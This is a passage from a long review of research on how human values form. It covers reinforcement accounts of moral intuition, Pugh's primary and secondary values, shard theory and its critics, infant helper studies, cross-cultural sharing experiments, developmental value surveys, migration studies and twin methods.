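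In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used this distinction to explain a puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but far fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies either way. Cushman argued that pushing people usually leads to tears and punishment in ordinary life, so the act has acquired a negative value that persists even when it would save lives. Flipping a switch to turn the trolley has not acquired this negative value because it has no history of such outcomes.

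He and his colleagues had already found some support for this. They asked people to perform pretend violence, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. The participants knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it or made a similar harmless movement. Those who watched saw the same apparent injury, so the difference seems to come from performing the act.

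Molly Crockett, also in 2013, added an inborn tendency to recoil from anything that predicts punishment. When people think a plan through step by step, they may drop it as soon as they reach something terrible. The footbridge plan starts with killing a man, so they may never fully consider the five people his death would save. Crockett's explanation doesn't require anyone to have learned from pushing people. It's hard to test against Cushman's, because most of what people recoil from has also been punished.

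The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that moral intuitions are less crude than either explanation can make them look, because emotional learning can build up a detailed picture of a situation, including risks that people can't put into words. A brother and sister who play Russian roulette once, survive, and feel closer afterwards haven't hurt anybody, but they have still done a terrible thing. Railton thinks people may object to Julie and Mark's night together for a similar reason. This fits Royzman's finding that students didn't believe the story's assurances about harm.

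If Railton is right about a particular feeling, it should change soon after people become convinced that the risk is gone, whereas a habit-like feeling should wear off only after many new experiences. Moral feelings may well include both kinds.

### Pugh's primary and secondary values

Long before this research, the decision scientist George Pugh had proposed a general division between inborn and learned values. He worked on automated planning systems, such as those for scheduling production. Such a system can search through plans and predict their results, but its designer has to supply the standard for judging them. In *Human Values, Free Will, and the Conscious Mind*, Pugh (1976) argued that evolution had supplied such a standard for the brain.

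Pugh called the built-in standards *primary values*. People experience them as the unpleasantness of pain and hunger or the pleasure of food and sex, and neither argument nor social pressure can change them. They do vary from moment to moment according to inherited rules, which is why food is less appealing after dinner. *Secondary values* are what people usually mean by "values", including moral and social principles. People develop these from personal and cultural experience because they can't work out the effects of every action from scratch. He thought people could sensibly debate and revise secondary values.

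Pugh thought people could not choose their primary values. To choose between two sets of values, a person needs some standard for preferring one, and that standard would be a more basic value. Without one, the choice would be random. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the most basic standards must be bodily pleasures and pains. Evolution may also have given people some innate concern for fairness, and Pugh allowed that innate values can produce an intuitive sense of right and wrong.

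Pugh also gave a reason to expect similar minds to diverge. When programmers moved one of these production schedulers to a computer that represented numbers slightly more or less precisely, its schedules might match the old ones for a few weeks. Then it would choose differently between two nearly equal options, and after that the schedules had little in common. Pugh thought that even two physically identical brains in the same surroundings would diverge like this, because tiny random fluctuations can determine whether a neuron fires. If values depend on a long chain of past choices, small accidents could eventually lead to different secondary values, though the primary values would stay the same.

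### Shard theory

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope published a more detailed account of how learned values form, which they called shard theory and wrote for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- Genes don't specify most of its circuits in detail. The circuits start out largely random and learn from experience.
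- It constantly predicts what it will sense next, and so builds up a model of the world.
- Inborn reward circuits strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to a reward, making them more likely in similar situations.

Turner and Pope also use the example of a baby and a juice pouch. At first she may get the pouch to her mouth by luck. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever she was doing and thinking, so she becomes more likely to grab a pouch when she sees one. Later she learns to turn towards a pouch she remembers is behind her. As her model of the world improves, she can think about where the juice might be and plan how to get it.

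Turner and Pope call the result a "juice shard", a set of learned influences on her decisions that becomes active when juice is nearby or on her mind. An adult has many shards. Each active shard makes some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely, and when several are active, the person's choice depends on their combined strength. On this view, a value is strong in some situations and almost absent in others.

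The child learns to want juice, not necessarily reward itself. This helps explain why many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect it to feel wonderful. The drug has never rewarded them, so they have formed no shard for taking it, and they can see that it would damage things they already care about.

Care for other people arises in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many repetitions, the person has a friendship shard, which can influence decisions even when the friend isn't there.

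But someone who learned only from smiles might come to care about smiles and not about the friend, like a manipulator who enjoys being smiled at. Shard theorists can reply that the friend's happiness is usually on a person's mind when the smile appears, so the reward strengthens concern for that too. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't predict which of the things on a person's mind they will come to value.

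#### Can genes make people fear death?

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution could not have used genes to directly build in a love of family or a fear of death. A child has to learn the concept of death, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from one person to the next. If genes don't determine where those neurons will be, they can't specify a connection from them to the neurons for fear.

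Nerve cells from the eye, however, connect to predictable places in the brain, so genes could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner thinks such detectors help people learn more abstract concerns.

Turner points out that the brains of people born blind are organised quite differently, so their concept of a person is probably in a different place. Yet they care about other people too. This counts against the suggestion that a concept could reliably form in the same region, which would let genes specify at least roughly where to look. Turner put the chance that evolution had found a way round the problem at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a discussion with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

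Those odds look too confident. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader argued that animals had systems for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had large brains. Seeing a lion changes the heartbeat and hormones, and the brain senses these changes. Genes could therefore attach value to bodily states and leave the brain to learn which events cause them.

Another reader gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched gosling has only a rough detector for nearby movement, but this is enough to train a detailed image of its mother. If a person walks past first, the gosling may follow the person, as we would expect with a rough detector. Turner can reply that both mechanisms still involve learning, but they suggest that genes could steer people quite reliably towards particular concepts without specifying where those concepts will form.

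### Heritability and deliberate thought

In *The heritability of human values*, evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) objected that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate. Twin and family studies link genetic differences to differences in many values, including political and religious ones. Miller added that the heritability of psychological traits often rises with age. He would expect heritability to fall as experience accumulates if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth.

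Pope replied that he did not dispute heritability, and guessed that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and it leaves open how much they do. For example, genes might make novelty more rewarding for one child than for another, and years of learning could then give the first child a taste for travel.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes explained in the same discussion why heritability might rise. Suppose Alice is born with rewards that would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but nobody mentions such ideas during her childhood. She can't adopt them until she hears about them as an adult. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what kind of inborn reward could have this effect. That is a serious gap, because the theory needs to link inborn rewards to every heritable value that seems remote from bodily pleasures.

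Pope's reply makes shard theory compatible with the twin studies, but it also means that those studies can't support the theory. Miller then changed his objection, saying that shard theorists ask what genes can build but neglect what a tendency such as jealousy evolved to do. An evolutionary explanation might predict which values people learn easily, and shard theory makes few such predictions.

Critics also object that the theory neglects top-down influences. A student who would rather watch television can remind herself of her exam and turn back to her notes. Imaging research suggests that deliberately directing attention involves a different brain network from the one that responds to whatever stands out. People also choose explicit goals by comparing possible futures, and they pick up many abstract values through language. Someone can read a book about factory farming and stop eating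 meat before anyone has rewarded them for it.

Turner and Pope accept that people plan. They suspect that the inborn learning process is fairly crude, but that people learn to guide it, for instance by reflecting on why something went well. The reader who gives up meat may already have had a strong aversion to suffering, which the book led her to connect with eating meat. These answers make shard theory more believable as an account of people, but they rely heavily on reflection and language, which the theory describes far less precisely than a baby's pursuit of juice.

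### Why reward may not settle what someone values

A philosophical objection applies to all theories that equate values with rewards or learned estimates. To learn how good an action is in a situation, a learner must already have divided the world into situations and actions, and the prediction-error rule doesn't provide that division.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, and feels nothing when she mixes them. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and this sometimes changes what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds some of her old values in how she frames her choices.

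Aronowitz argues that Masha's question is more than a reflection of her past, and compares people with a robot built to get through hedge mazes. The robot's designer fixes its goal first, then picks the simplest map that serves that goal. Anyone who knew the goal and the mazes could work out the map, so the map adds nothing to the robot's values. But people's ways of dividing up the world have other sources.

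When French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key at the start of each new event, the French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. Because the way a person divides experience into events comes partly from language, upbringing and old commitments, no one could derive it from the person's current rewards. But it still affects what the person does, so Aronowitz counts it as part of what the person values.

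The argument shows that two people with the same rewards can behave differently because they see different options. It is less clear whether Masha's question expresses a value. She wouldn't call the dietary laws important, so on Schwartz's definition she no longer values them. Aronowitz also cites no experiment showing that abandoned values survive this way, and the videos were about movement. Shard theory can accommodate much of the argument, since its shards become active according to how a person understands the situation, but it would then have to treat that understanding as a source of values alongside reward.

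### Rigoli's model of ultimate values

Shards belong to particular contexts, but some people seem to organise their whole lives around one aim. Rigoli offers a mathematical theory of how this happens, with three levels of values. *Basic values*, at the bottom, are inborn experiences such as pain, food and social esteem. *Contextual values* lead to basic values in a particular setting. An *ultimate value*, at the top, is an aim that a person pursues across settings. The person adopts it because it seems likely to bring more of the basic values, but then pursues it for its own sake.

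Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who considers devoting himself to conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each aim implies a certain action in each setting, and each action has some probability of bringing a reward. He made up the numbers to illustrate the theory.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
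| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The brain then estimates how likely each aim is, given that a reward occurs. By Bayes' rule, each aim's probability is proportional to its average reward multiplied by its initial appeal. If the settings are equally common and the aims initially equally appealing, conquest gets 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.5, and the others get 0.25 each. Rigoli gives 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury. The table can produce these figures only if Alexander favours conquest over philosophy from the start, and the model doesn't explain where that preference comes from.

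Once Alexander has chosen conquest, he pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks people evolved to do this because following a general rule is easier than working out the best action every time. Strong cues can still override the rule, as when a man who puts his family first sees a bottle and may give in and drink.

The theory predicts that people in similar societies and circumstances will develop similar ultimate values, because their basic values are nearly the same. But philosophy and luxury are exactly equal in the table, so if conquest were impossible, a slight difference in initial appeal would lead two otherwise identical princes to live very different lives, much like Pugh's schedulers.

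It's also doubtful that most people have a single overriding aim. The surgeon who is ambitious at work and devoted at home doesn't seem to have one. Shard theory describes such a person better than Rigoli's model, which suits people with one dominant aim, such as a hermit or a conqueror.

### Why values feel important

These theories explain how people acquire values better than they explain why values feel important. Pugh says that the unpleasantness of pain is how a person experiences a primary value. Learned values could then get their feeling from what people have learned to expect. Marta may feel uneasy when the old man on her bus sways, because she has often seen people fall and get hurt.

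Rigoli separates two aspects of felt importance. How vigorously people pursue an aim depends on how much better it seems than the alternatives, while their mood depends on how much reward they expect from it. A penitent who believes that the purpose of life is to suffer can therefore be both devoted and miserable, because he expects any other life to end in hell. He needn't be aware of this calculation, only of the desire and gloom it produces.

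But the prediction-error rule would work just as well in a machine that felt nothing. Pugh conceded this, calling consciousness a mystery that a theory of values did not need to solve. Even in animals, learning to pursue something and enjoying it can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still lick their lips when someone puts sugar on their tongues.

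Reward theories also have trouble explaining the difference between wanting something and thinking it matters. A smoker's craving may be stronger than any of his moral feelings, and the learning rule explains it well. He may still wish he didn't have the craving, and feel ashamed when he gives in. Adding a second learned value that opposes smoking would describe this conflict, but it wouldn't explain why he regards one motive as his own and the other as an affliction.

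## Studies that test children and follow people over time

Theories of how values form disagree about what a child starts with. Reward theorists assume a few inborn pleasures and pains, while Pugh allowed that evolution might also have built in some concern for fairness. Babies are useful for testing this because they have had little time to learn. Since they can't answer questions, researchers put on puppet shows and record which puppet the babies reach for or look at longer.

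### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. It got up a gentle slope but failed twice on a steeper one. On its third try, either a helper pushed it up from below or a hinderer pushed it down from above. The babies watched both scenes in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then offered them the two characters, and 14 of the 16 older babies and all 12 younger ones reached for the helper.

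To check whether babies simply like things that push upwards, Hamlin and her colleagues replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. A new group of babies chose the two characters equally often. The researchers suggested that people may not need to learn to judge others by how they treat someone else.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) noticed in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top. Perhaps babies like bouncing and so liked the character they had seen just before it. When the researchers moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, most ten-month-olds chose the hinderer.

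Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber in this version had loose pupils that rolled downwards, so it seemed to look down the hill. Babies may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top, and if so, they had no reason to see anyone as helping or hindering it. She showed each team's videos to a separate group of babies. Over the same period, she showed other babies new videos that separated the bounce from the direction of the climber's eyes.

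| Experiment | What the babies saw | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at the top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounce at both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin | The 2007 videos: bounce at the top, eyes fixed uphill | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin | Scarf's videos: bounce at the top, eyes loose | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin | New videos: no bounce, eyes fixed uphill | 19 of 25 |
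| Hamlin | New videos: bounce at the top, eyes loose | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's laboratory, babies preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, and the bounce made no difference. That supports her explanation. But the table also shows that with a bounce at the top and loose eyes, Scarf's babies mostly chose the helper and Hamlin's didn't. Results can easily differ between groups as small as 16 or 24 babies, even in the same test.

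Larger tests did not reproduce the original finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 toddlers reached for the helper. The hill study was then repeated by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of the babies who saw the climber, and 55.85% of those who saw an eyeless block chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. Hamlin was a member of the team, so the result is unlikely to be due to a sceptic repeating the experiment carelessly.

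Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) later reported a positive result in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. They used a different show, in which a bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. Twenty-four 11-month-olds watched at home over video calls. When both rabbits later appeared side by side, the babies looked at the helper for an average of 10.06 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.58. Twenty-two of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

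Woo and colleagues offer several reasons why they succeeded where ManyBabies failed. The ball show may work better than the hill, looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and babies born around the pandemic lockdowns may have been wary of the strangers who offered them the puppets. The last reason can't explain the failure of Schlingloff's team, who published in April 2020. The others fit poorly with the results of Margoni and Tan (2026). Their paper, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, pooled 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old. They estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly, and that the figure is much the same whichever show the children watch and whether researchers measure looking or reaching.

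The estimate of 64% may be too high, because larger studies found smaller effects. This pattern often appears when small studies are published only if they succeed, although Margoni and Tan found no sign that researchers had left failures unpublished. The ManyBabies result is more trustworthy for the hill show because the laboratories fixed their methods in advance and tested many more babies, but it doesn't rule out a modest preference in other shows.

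#### Is there an inborn moral sense?

Even a reliable preference at eleven months wouldn't show that babies are born with it. By then people have fed and comforted them thousands of times, and they may have learned that those who give things back are good to be near. Evidence from younger babies would be stronger. In an earlier experiment with the hill show, Hamlin's team found that three-month-olds looked at the helper for about 13 seconds and at the hinderer for about 6. But the helper's scene included the bounce, and three months is long enough to learn something about people.

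The preference is also fragile. In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had one rabbit puppet act out of character one time in five, which still made it far more consistent than real parents and siblings. About half the babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit (27 of 48 when the odd act came last, and 35 of 69 when it came first). In one analysis of looking times, babies did favour the more helpful rabbit when the odd act came last, but in two others they didn't.

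Liking a helper is also different from thinking that hindering is wrong. Turiel's interviewers could ask a four-year-old whether hitting would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but babies can't answer such questions. A baby who reaches for the helper may only want a useful companion. The evidence therefore supports a weak early attraction to helpful characters in some settings, but not an inborn moral code. This attraction could make it easier to learn to value kindness.

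### When children of different societies part ways

If children everywhere start with similar feelings and then learn different values, children from different societies should differ more as they get older. Researchers have tested this by giving children sweets to divide.

In 2015 Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and their colleagues reported an experiment with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, the United States, Mexico, Peru, India, Senegal and Uganda. Two children sat facing each other, and the experimenter put sweets on a tray for each of them. One child could pull a green handle to deliver the sweets to both, or a red handle so that neither got any. Some offers were equal, while in others the child with the handles would get one sweet and the other child four, or the other way round.

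By middle childhood, children in all seven societies had begun to refuse offers that gave the other child more, giving up their one sweet to stop the other child getting four. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also refused offers that gave *them* more, and they started doing so later.

A child who refuses one sweet because someone else would get four may be acting from envy rather than fairness, so these results don't establish that a sense of fairness is universal at first and that some cultures then extend it. Refusing four sweets when the other child would get one is more convincing evidence of fairness because the child gives up the larger share. But a child who accepts the four isn't necessarily selfish. Pulling the red handle to refuse wastes all five sweets and leaves the other child with nothing, so a child who has learned never to waste food might reasonably pull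 the green handle. The researchers also worked with particular communities, so their results don't show how a whole country's children behave.

Bailey House and his colleagues looked more directly at learning in a 2020 study of eight societies. The participants included city dwellers in Germany, the United States, Argentina and India, and members of smaller communities such as the Hadza of Tanzania, many of whom live by hunting and gathering. Children from preschool age into their teens chose between one reward each for themselves and another child, or two for themselves and none for the other child. Adults made the same kind of choice, and the researchers asked other adults in each society which choice was right.

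Adults tended to be more generous in societies where people thought generosity was the correct choice. Young children's choices varied much less across societies, but in middle childhood they became more like those of local adults. Before some of the children chose, the researchers also had them hear an adult say that one of the choices was right. Children became more responsive to these statements at about the age when choices began to diverge between societies, and this change was similar in all the societies studied.

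House's team concluded that children all over the world develop the same readiness to follow norms, and behave differently because the norms differ. This is a good explanation of how similar minds can come to act differently, and it fits Haidt's idea that children are prepared to pick up what their culture emphasises. But the experiment measured what children did after hearing about a norm, not what they cared about. A girl who shares because people around her expect it may come to value sharing for its own sake, or she may stop when she moves away. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it didn't follow the same children over time.

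### Early relationships and later conscience

From the 1990s onwards, the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues at the University of Iowa filmed mothers and toddlers together in the laboratory and at home, and tested the same children again when they were older.

In a typical session, the mother told her child not to touch a shelf of very attractive toys and asked the child to tidy up some ordinary ones. Observers distinguished *committed compliance*, in which the child took up the task willingly and kept going without reminders, from *situational compliance*, in which the child cooperated but stopped whenever the mother stopped prompting. The mother then left the room, and the observers recorded whether the child touched the forbidden toys. At later ages, children played games that were almost impossible to win without cheating, while they believed that nobody was watching.

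Toddlers who showed committed compliance were more likely to leave the toys alone after their mothers left. Kochanska also rated how readily mother and child responded to each other and how much they enjoyed being together. Children in the pairs with higher ratings tended to follow rules when alone later on and to show more guilt after mishaps. These results fit the theories of internalisation, which also stress warmth and light pressure.

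The kind of parenting that best supported a child's conscience seemed to depend on the child's temperament. In a 1997 study, Kochanska found that easily frightened toddlers showed a stronger conscience at about age five if their mothers disciplined them gently. For fearless toddlers, gentle discipline made little difference, but a secure and responsive relationship with the mother predicted a stronger conscience. Kochanska proposed that a mild rebuke makes an easily frightened child uneasy enough to pay attention, while a fearless child needs another reason to cooperate, such as wanting to please someone he loves.

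The observers watched children's behaviour instead of relying on mothers' reports, and they measured the relationship years before some of the outcomes, but these strengths don't establish what caused what. As with Hoffman's findings, the influence may run from child to parent. An easygoing toddler may draw more warmth from his mother and also find it easier to resist forbidden toys at five. Mothers pass on genes as well as rules, so a patient mother may have a patient child even if her patience has no effect on him. Poverty or illness in the family could harm both the relationship and the child's self-control. Researchers can adjust for a child's earlier behaviour, but only as far as they have measured it. Trials that randomly assign some parents to coaching would provide stronger evidence, as would studies of adopted children, who don't share their adoptive parents' genes.

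It is also unclear what the tests measure. A child who won't touch the toys may care about honesty or about doing what adults tell him. His restraint could reflect what Schwartz calls conformity rather than benevolence.

### How children's values take shape

To study the whole range of Schwartz's values in children, psychologists replaced abstract words with pictures. In the Picture-Based Value Survey, children see 20 drawings of a character doing something that expresses a value, such as helping someone, and sort the drawings from very important to not at all important. For children who can't read, another test uses short cartoons. The child watches five at a time and picks the one most like them and the one least like them.

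With these tests, researchers have found Schwartz's circle in groups of children as young as five to seven. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, Döring, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) tested 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries and found that the children's values already resembled those of adults in their broad structure and even in their usual order of importance.

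The circle describes a pattern across many children and can appear even if individual children answer rather erratically, so it doesn't show that most five-year-olds have a settled set of values. Children's choices become more consistent between about five and nine, and the ten values become easier to tell apart as children approach adolescence. The structure may also exist before age five, which may only be the youngest age at which children can do the tests.

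#### Do muddled values change more?

Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, asked whether a child's values are more likely to change if they fit together badly. For example, a boy who says that obeying the rules and going his own way both matter most to him will often find it hard to do both, so he might come to care less about one of them.

The researchers combined 13 samples from six countries, with a total of 7,126 children and teenagers who had each answered at least twice. The samples' average starting ages ranged from 6 to 18. For each sample, the researchers drew a map with the ten values arranged in a ring, and placed every child as close as possible to the values that child rated highest. They measured incoherence by how poorly this position fit the child's ratings. The fit was good when the ratings followed the order of the ring, and poor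 when a child rated opposite values alike or neighbouring values very differently.

Children with a larger misfit at the start tended to change more. The average correlation was between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers compared children with the ring that emerged from their own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical ring. Misfit therefore statistically accounted for about 2% to 16% of the differences in how much children changed. Of the 88 correlations in the individual samples, 80 were clearly positive, and the link showed little sign of depending on age.

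Children may feel uncomfortable when their values conflict, or find that they can't act on all of them. They may also gradually adopt the more coherent values of the people around them. But random answers could also explain the findings. A bored eight-year-old who picks pictures at random will seem to have incoherent values, and will seem to have changed when he picks at random again a year later.

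The results give some reason to take this seriously. Correlations with the change between two rounds ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. When the researchers estimated a trend from three or more rounds, which should smooth out some careless answers, the range was 0.15 to 0.29. The two ranges also came from different sets of samples, which may explain part of the difference. Testing children twice within a week or two would help, because their values would hardly change in that time but careless answers could still vary.

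In many of the maps, achievement was also closer to conservation values than to power, its neighbour in Schwartz's circle. Daniel and colleagues suggest that children may connect success with obedience because teachers reward both.

#### Which values rise and fall

Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, followed Swiss pupils through their first two years of primary school and had teachers rate their behaviour. They describe their work as one of a few studies that have tracked the same children over several years. In those studies, self-transcendence values such as benevolence became more important during primary school, while achievement and power became less important. Both trends were stronger in younger children. Openness to change also rose steadily and conservation fell. In Western countries, children start school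 caring more about conservation than openness, but usually reverse that order later.

At least for kindness and power, the same pattern would appear if children only learned which answers adults like. That explanation works less well for openness and conservation, since teachers don't usually reward pupils for caring less about the rules. The pandemic also complicates the results, because it may have affected the youngest children most. Still, children get better at thinking about other people's minds during these years, which gives them a new way to understand what kindness is for.

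The trend towards concern for others doesn't continue smoothly into adolescence, when self-enhancement and openness usually become more important, while self-transcendence and conservation stagnate or decline. This fits with teenagers trying to become independent of their parents and win a place among their peers. By about age ten, however, children already tend to keep their positions relative to one another. A child who cares more about kindness than her classmates do will probably still do so a few years later, even if all of them have become more interested in status.

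### How much adults change

Stability in adults can also mean either that people keep their positions relative to others, which psychologists call rank-order stability, or that the group's average stays the same. If a recession made everyone in a town care slightly more about security, the average would rise, but the person who cared about it most would still rank first.

Adults' values are fairly stable in both senses. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported in 2016 that people largely kept their relative positions and the averages changed little. Small changes can still add up over decades. Lake and colleagues found that people hold on most firmly to their most important values, which suggests that people reverse their deepest priorities less often than they reorder their less important ones.

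One reason for this stability may be that adults choose surroundings that suit them. In 2014 Anat Bardi and her colleagues published studies of police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation early on. For example, students who already valued helping people had chosen psychology. A difference in values between police officers and psychologists therefore doesn't by itself show that their training shaped those values. Bardi's team found clearer signs of adaptation among the migrants, whose lives had changed in more ways.

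#### Migration

Migration is a useful test because it changes a person's surroundings without changing their genes or childhood. Ideally, researchers measure people's values before they leave, as Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues did with Ingrian Finns, descendants of Finnish settlers in Russia, who were moving to Finland. After the move, the migrants gave more importance to universalism and security and less to power and achievement. By a later follow-up, the migrants' values had moved back towards where they started.

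The rebound makes it hard to say that Finland gave them new values. Arriving in a new country may make anyone more concerned with safety and fair treatment, and the concern may fade once they have a job and a flat. People who choose to migrate also differ from those who stay, and the researchers couldn't see how the migrants would have changed if they had stayed in Russia.

*Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents* (Ohana, Seth Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) followed 180 teenagers who had moved to Israel from the former Soviet Union. The teenagers answered questions four times over two years, starting on average almost three years after they arrived. The researchers tested whether values predicted later changes in aggression, or aggression predicted later changes in values.

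The researchers found that aggression predicted later changes in teenagers' values, but not that values predicted later changes in aggression. Teenagers who reported behaving more aggressively came to care more about self-enhancement and openness over time, and less about self-transcendence and conservation. Parents' reports of aggression predicted only the rise in self-enhancement.

These results suggest that people sometimes adjust their values to their behaviour. A boy who starts fighting to protect himself from classmates may decide that he is the kind of person who cares about being strong. But he may also have joined friends who encourage both fighting and admiration for strength. The study can't show that migration contributed to the change, because it didn't measure the teenagers before they migrated or compare them with Israeli-born teenagers. Other researchers have found effects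 of values on behaviour and of behaviour on values among children and teenagers who hadn't migrated.

### Telling age from generation

Hardly anyone has followed the same people from youth to old age with a modern values questionnaire. Comparing people of different ages at one time is much easier. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) did this with 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online *TIME* magazine quiz that matched their values to those of Star Wars characters.

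As in earlier research, concern for security was higher at later ages in adulthood. The quiz had two questions for each of the ten values, and averaging the answers hid some of the age differences. Answers to the 20 separate questions predicted people's age better than scores for the ten values or the four higher-order groups did. The two security questions, about being organised and having a stable government, were only weakly correlated. A higher security score among older people could therefore mean that they care more about being organised, about stable government, or both.

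The sample is huge but skews young, with an average age of 27.5, and some ages had only 25 participants. The 70-year-olds who take a Star Wars quiz may not be typical of people their age. Even a perfect sample couldn't show that people become more concerned with security as they age, because 70-year-olds and 30-year-olds also belong to different generations.

Suppose a survey in 2000 finds that the average importance people give to security is 0 among 30-year-olds, 0.2 among 50-year-olds and 0.4 among 70-year-olds. This pattern has at least three possible explanations, and a second survey in 2020 can distinguish only some of them.

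| Age | Survey in 2000 | 2020, if people change as they age | 2020, if generations differ and nobody changes | 2020, if generations differ and events raise everyone by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

People who were 50 in 2000 will still score 0.2 at 70 if nobody changes, but 0.4 if ageing raises their score. Researchers who follow them can therefore tell these two explanations apart. They can't, however, distinguish ageing from a combination of generational differences and events, which also predicts 0.4.

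More data of the same kind won't help, because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth:

0.01 × age = 0.01 × survey year − 0.01 × birth year

The left side describes people whose scores rise by 0.01 with each year of age. The right side describes people whose scores aren't affected by age itself. Instead, events add 0.01 a year to everyone's score, and each new birth year starts 0.01 lower than the one before. Both sides give the same score for every person in every survey.

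To separate the effects of age, generation and historical events, researchers can compare countries with different histories, since a financial crisis or a war in one country shouldn't raise concern for security at the same rate in all the others. They can also look for bends in a trend, such as a rise in openness during the teens followed by a fall, which steady differences between generations can't explain. If surveys several decades apart find the bend at the same age, ageing or the usual events of that stage of life are the likely cause. The growing concern for security in adulthood is harder to interpret because it looks more like a steady trend, which steady differences between generations could also produce.

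## Studies of twins, adoptees, parents and friends

Parents and children tend to hold somewhat similar values, but studies that follow families over time can't easily show why. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) describes four possible explanations: parents influence their children, children influence their parents, they share genes, and they live in similar surroundings. A mother who cares about tradition may teach it to her son or pass on genes that incline him towards it, or they may both live in a village where everyone does. Twins and adopted children help researchers tell these explanations apart because they share genes and homes in unusual combinations.

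### The twin method

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

To estimate how much genes matter, researchers divide the differences among people into three parts that add up to 1. One part goes with genes, and its size is the heritability. Another is the shared environment, meaning influences that make children of one family alike, such as the home and its income. The rest is the non-shared environment, which covers everything else that makes them differ, including measurement error. In the simplest version of the method:

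identical twins' correlation = genes + shared environment

fraternal twins' correlation = half of genes + shared environment

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of the genetic part, so doubling the difference gives the heritability. Suppose identical twins correlate 0.45 in how much they care about benevolence, and fraternal twins correlate 0.25:

- Genes: 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, or 40%
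- Shared environment: 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, or 5%
- Non-shared environment: 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, or 55%

*Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour* (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023) calls the doubled difference a first estimate. It can be very rough. With about 135 pairs each of identical and fraternal twins, the margin of error around the 40% would run from near zero to about 80%. Researchers narrow the margin by recruiting more twins or by adding parents and other siblings.

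### What heritability means

A heritability of 40% describes differences among the people in one population at one time. It doesn't mean that 40% of any one person's kindness comes from genes and 60% from upbringing.

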